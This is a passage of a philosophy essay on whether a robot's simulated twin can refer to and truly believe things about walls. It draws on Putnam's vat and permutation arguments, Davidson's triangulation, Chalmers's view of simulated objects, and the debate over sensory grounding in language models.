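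This reply is correct, but it also shows how little the argument establishes. A traveller who wakes up on a train knows that "I am here" is true and still doesn't know which town she is in. A brain in a vat can also go through Putnam's argument and conclude "I am not a brain in a vat", which is true in its language. Nobody can tell from the argument whether they are speaking that language or ours. The philosopher Thomas Nagel drew the sceptical conclusion in 1986 that perhaps I can't even think the truth about my situation, because I lack the concepts for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* also says it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves.

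The twin may even have the concepts it needs to think that it is in a simulation. Twin Earth works for "water" because two different liquids can appear the same, but it is hard to construct a similar case for "two", "cause" or "follows a rule". Suppose the twin thinks "everything I sense is the output of a device that carries out a computation". If "computation" is a mathematical term, this thought means the same for the twin as for the robot, so it is true for the twin and Putnam's argument doesn't apply.

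### Davidson on causes and content

Donald Davidson argued in 1981 that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and he reprinted the argument with some second thoughts in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). He accepted from the comparison argument that people can't step outside their beliefs to check them against the world. He also held that sensations cause beliefs but never justify them, so only another belief can be a reason for a belief. He therefore looked for a reason to trust beliefs in general that was not one more piece of evidence, and found it in how beliefs get their content.

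Suppose a technician finds a robot whose language she doesn't know. It prints "glorp" from time to time, and she wants to translate this.

1. She can observe what makes the robot print "glorp", but she knows neither what the word means nor what the robot believes. If she knew one, she could work out the other.
2. She notices that it usually prints "glorp" when there is a wall within a metre, so she provisionally translates the word as "there is a wall ahead".
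3. This translation makes most of the robot's "glorp" statements true. If the robot once prints "glorp" at a brown curtain, she can count that as a mistake.
4. If it printed "glorp" at curtains nine times out of ten, she would conclude that the word means "curtain". She would not conclude that the robot is nearly always wrong about walls.

Davidson thought every interpreter has to proceed roughly this way. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Any particular belief can be false, but only against a background of true ones.

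The technician and the robot could agree because they make the same mistakes. Davidson answered this worry by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what causes the robot's statements. This interpreter would use the same method and would also find most of the robot's beliefs true. Since the interpreter makes no errors, most of those beliefs would be true.

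The philosophers Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed. If a referee were on the pitch, the players would be obeying the rules, but it doesn't follow that they are obeying them now. The objection is sound, but if Davidson is right that causes fix the content of beliefs, he doesn't need the omniscient interpreter, because that claim already implies that the robot's simplest beliefs are mostly true.

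The claim also depends on the assumption that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes. A sceptic can deny this and hold that a mind could have beliefs that no interpreter could make sense of. The method shows how to translate a speaker who is mostly right, but it doesn't show that every speaker must be mostly right.

An interpreter who can inspect the simulator will notice that W17 appears in the twin's output when there is a wall record at the next position, and will translate W17 as being about that record. Richard Rorty likewise concluded that if a brain has always been in a vat, the best translation of its words makes them about the vat and the computer. So Davidson's argument implies that most of the twin's beliefs are true, but that they are about the simulator.

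We must also decide which cause of "glorp" gives the word its meaning. Reflected light, a pattern on the camera's sensor and a current in a wire all come between a wall and the robot's printout. Each regularly precedes "glorp", so we need a reason to say that it means "wall" instead of one of these. Quine had tied meaning to the stimulation of the senses, but Davidson objected that this invites scepticism, since the same stimulation could come from a very different world. His later answer was triangulation. Two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, and the content of their thoughts is the shared cause where the two causal chains meet. On this account, "glorp" means "wall" because the technician and the robot both respond to the wall, while only the robot responds to the current in its wire.

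Davidson concluded that thought requires communication with others. Taken strictly, this means a robot that has always been alone has no beliefs, and neither does its simulated twin. If the twin could talk with another program in the same simulation, the wall records might be the shared cause of their responses.

In 1987, Davidson withdrew several of his descriptions of the argument. He no longer thought that it was a coherence theory of truth or that "correspondence without confrontation" summed it up. He also conceded to Rorty that he was telling the sceptic "to get lost" rather than refuting him, but he still thought his account of communication gave him the right to dismiss the sceptic.

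### Whether a simulated wall is a real wall

If the twin's beliefs are about the simulator's records, they may seem to be about something other than walls. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that such records simply are the walls of the twin's world. He first set this out in "The Matrix as Metaphysics", a 2003 essay on the film, and developed it in the 2022 book *Reality+*. In outline:

1. Suppose physicists discovered that particles consist of something more basic, a computation. They would not conclude that there are no tables. They would conclude that tables ultimately consist of computation, much as earlier physicists concluded that tables consist of atoms and are mostly empty space.
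2. Suppose they also discovered that some being outside our space and time had started this computation. That would be a discovery about the origin of tables, and there would still be tables.
3. To say that someone has always lived in a complete simulation is to say roughly these two things about their world, and perhaps also that their mind is outside it.
4. So someone who has always lived in a simulation is right to believe that there are tables. They may be wrong about what tables are made of at the lowest level, which few people have an opinion about anyway.

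Like a wall, a wall record stays in place when the twin turns around, looks the same from the same position, and stops the twin from moving forward. Chalmers's view implies that when the twin says "there is a wall ahead" in its own language, the statement is true.

What the twin's statements are about depends on how the simulator works. Because the twin's stream matches the robot's bit for bit, the technicians could simply play the twin a recording of the robot's signals. The simulator would then have no wall record, and nothing would have stopped the twin if it had turned left. The images would match the twin's commands only because the twin happened to send the same commands as the robot. Or the technicians could run a cable from the robot's camera to the twin, so that the twin's images came from a real brick wall in another building. The same stream is therefore compatible with a simulated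 wall, a real wall somewhere else, or no wall.

Even a simulator that keeps records might compute only what the camera is about to show. If it hasn't yet assigned a colour to the far side of a wall, "the far side is green" is neither true nor false, or perhaps false. Chalmers accepts that partial simulations like this can make some ordinary beliefs false. He accepts that simulations that began recently can too, for the same reason that a brain put in a vat yesterday would have some false beliefs.

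A more basic objection is that a wall takes up space, whereas a record takes up a few bytes on a chip and isn't in front of anything. Chalmers replies that physics describes space only through the part it plays in the laws of nature, so whatever plays that part in the simulation is the twin's space. Anyone who thinks there is more to space than this will reject the reply. The reply also requires the simulation to reproduce real causal relations and not only an abstract pattern, or Newman's objection would apply. A working simulator meets this requirement, since changing a wall record would change what the twin sees and where it can go.

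Some philosophers treat statements about virtual objects as true only within a story, like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". This view suits a person playing a video game, who knows about the real world outside the game. It suits the twin less well, because the twin isn't pretending and has never known another world to compare this one with.

### Why true sentences don't settle reference

Putnam also argued that even if every sentence an agent accepts is true, this doesn't determine what its words refer to. This argument applies to the robot as much as to the twin.

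Suppose the robot's world contains only two things, a brick wall on the left and a wooden door on the right. Its language has two names, "Al" and "Bo", and two other expressions. Here are two ways to read them:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Al" | The wall | The door |
| "Bo" | The door | The wall |
| "is brick" | True of the wall only | True of the door only |
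| "is left of" | The wall is to the door | The door is to the wall |

"Al is brick" is true on both readings. On the ordinary reading, "Al" refers to the wall, and "is brick" is true of the wall. On the swapped reading, "Al" refers to the door, and "is brick" is true of the door. "Bo is brick" is false on both readings, and "Al is left of Bo" is true on both. Sentences built from these with "not", "or", "some" and "all" also have the same truth value on both readings, because every simple sentence does.

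The two readings can also agree about what would happen if things changed. The swapped "is brick" could mean "is paired with something made of brick", with the wall and the door paired with each other. If a builder then replaced the wall with a wooden one, "Al is brick" would become false on both readings. Putnam reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" referred to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing the sentence's truth value in any possible situation.

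A natural response is that "Al" refers to the wall because the wall causes the robot to use the name. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence to the theory, "names refer to what causes their use", and that a swap can reinterpret "causes" as well. In 1984 the philosopher David Lewis replied that, under this proposal, causation itself fixes reference, whatever anybody says about it. He also held that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, with being brick a better candidate than being paired with something brick. Lewis's point about causation seems right, and Putnam's vat argument needs something like it, because that argument starts from the claim that causal connections limit what words can refer to.

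Davidson accepted that different schemes of interpretation can fit a speaker equally well, and he did not see this as a problem. He compared them to scales of measurement. If a sack weighs 10 kilograms, it also weighs about 22 pounds, and both are measurements of the same weight, as long as nobody switches scales partway through.

The swap is harmless for the robot's purposes, because every sentence has the same truth value on both readings. It matters more for comparing the robot with its twin. If each of the simulator's wall records matches one wall in the robot's building, someone could read all the twin's sentences as being about the building, and they would be just as true. So the success of the twin's sentences can't show that they are about the simulator. If anything shows this, it is what causes the twin to use them.

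### Thinking without any senses

The twin has inputs, but Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asked what a being could think if it had never had any. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an earlier example, the floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists.

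Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine a pure thinker that does arithmetic, and that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons and finds the same weakness in each. For instance, some concepts, such as "red", may depend on the senses, and the meanings of some words, such as "water", may depend on the speaker's surroundings, but it doesn't follow that "two" depends on either. He admits that his case is brief and not conclusive, and he thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never develop the ability to think.

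A pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am" and "something causes my thoughts". It could also suppose that the outside world contains three quantities that obey certain laws. But it could not fully grasp redness or point to anything as "that", and it could not think of Barack Obama, because it would have no connection with him. Chalmers concludes that its thoughts about the outside world would be almost entirely about structure.

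Chalmers then considers a being that receives only text. It can pick up the name "Obama" from sentences about Obama, and the name connects it to the man because he is part of the reason people wrote those sentences. If two identical beings of this kind read text from Earth and Twin Earth respectively, they would use "water" to refer to different liquids. If language models can think, they are in this position. Chalmers claims only that their lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, and he leaves aside other objections, such as that they lack consciousness.

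He also cites evidence that text contains a good deal of sensory structure. Models trained on text about colours arrange the colours in nearly the same pattern as models that also process images. In tests such as law school exams, a version of GPT-4 that could process images did little better than one that couldn't.

Other researchers think that this connection belongs to the people who wrote the text. Harnad takes this view in *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text represent more than patterns in language, particularly after training on human feedback, because these models stand in the right causal and historical relation to the world. Harnad replies that the right relation is the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves, which no text-only model has. *A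 Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that a model exploits human grounding without having any of its own.

The same paper cites experiments that complicate this picture, in which Wu and colleagues gave models separate symbols for things in a scene and for words in speech. After a matching scene, the models gave the right word a higher probability than how often the two appeared together would predict, so they had learned some link between word and thing. The paper treats such links as too limited to count as real grounding. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) offers a partial compromise, in which language works like an index to perception. On this view, a system can use language well and still miss whatever it can't look up with its own senses.

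Part of this disagreement is about two different abilities, having a thought that can be true and being able to test it. The senses seem much more important for the second. A being that has only read about walls may be able to think that there is a wall in a certain corridor, and if Chalmers is right, its thought is true if there is one. But it can only read more text and judge how far to trust the writers, whereas Harnad's robot could go to the corridor and look.

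### What the twin can judge correctly

The views imply different verdicts on the twin's statements. The table applies to a twin that has always lived in a simulation with wall records and, for Davidson's view, also has another program to talk to.

| View | What the twin's word for walls refers to | "There is a wall ahead" | "A computation produces everything I sense" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | Walls like the robot's | False | True |
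| Harnad | Nothing, since the twin has no contact with walls | No truth value | No truth value |
| Putnam | Whatever in the simulator produces wall images | True | False, if "computation" refers only to what simulated computers do |
| Davidson | The cause that the twin shares with the other program | Usually true | False, on the same condition |
| Chalmers | Walls that consist of computation | True | True |

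The plain reading is most convincing if engineers gave the twin the word "wall" and it uses the word as they do, much as a reader can pick up the name "Obama" from text. If the twin invented the symbol W17, it is much harder to see why W17 should refer to brick walls the twin has never encountered. W17 then more plausibly refers to the simulator's records, and most of the twin's everyday statements about those records are true.

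But the twin can't tell from its stream which of these cases it is in, because that depends on who chose its symbols, whether someone recently moved its program, and whether the simulator keeps records or plays a recording. Even on the views most favourable to the twin, it can be right that there is a wall ahead without knowing what walls are in its world.

The twin can also still be wrong. If it holds a simulated photograph of a wall in front of its simulated camera, "W17 ahead" is false even on Putnam's and Chalmers's views, because there is no wall record in front of the twin. Like the robot, the twin would detect the mistake when it moved forward and registered no bump.
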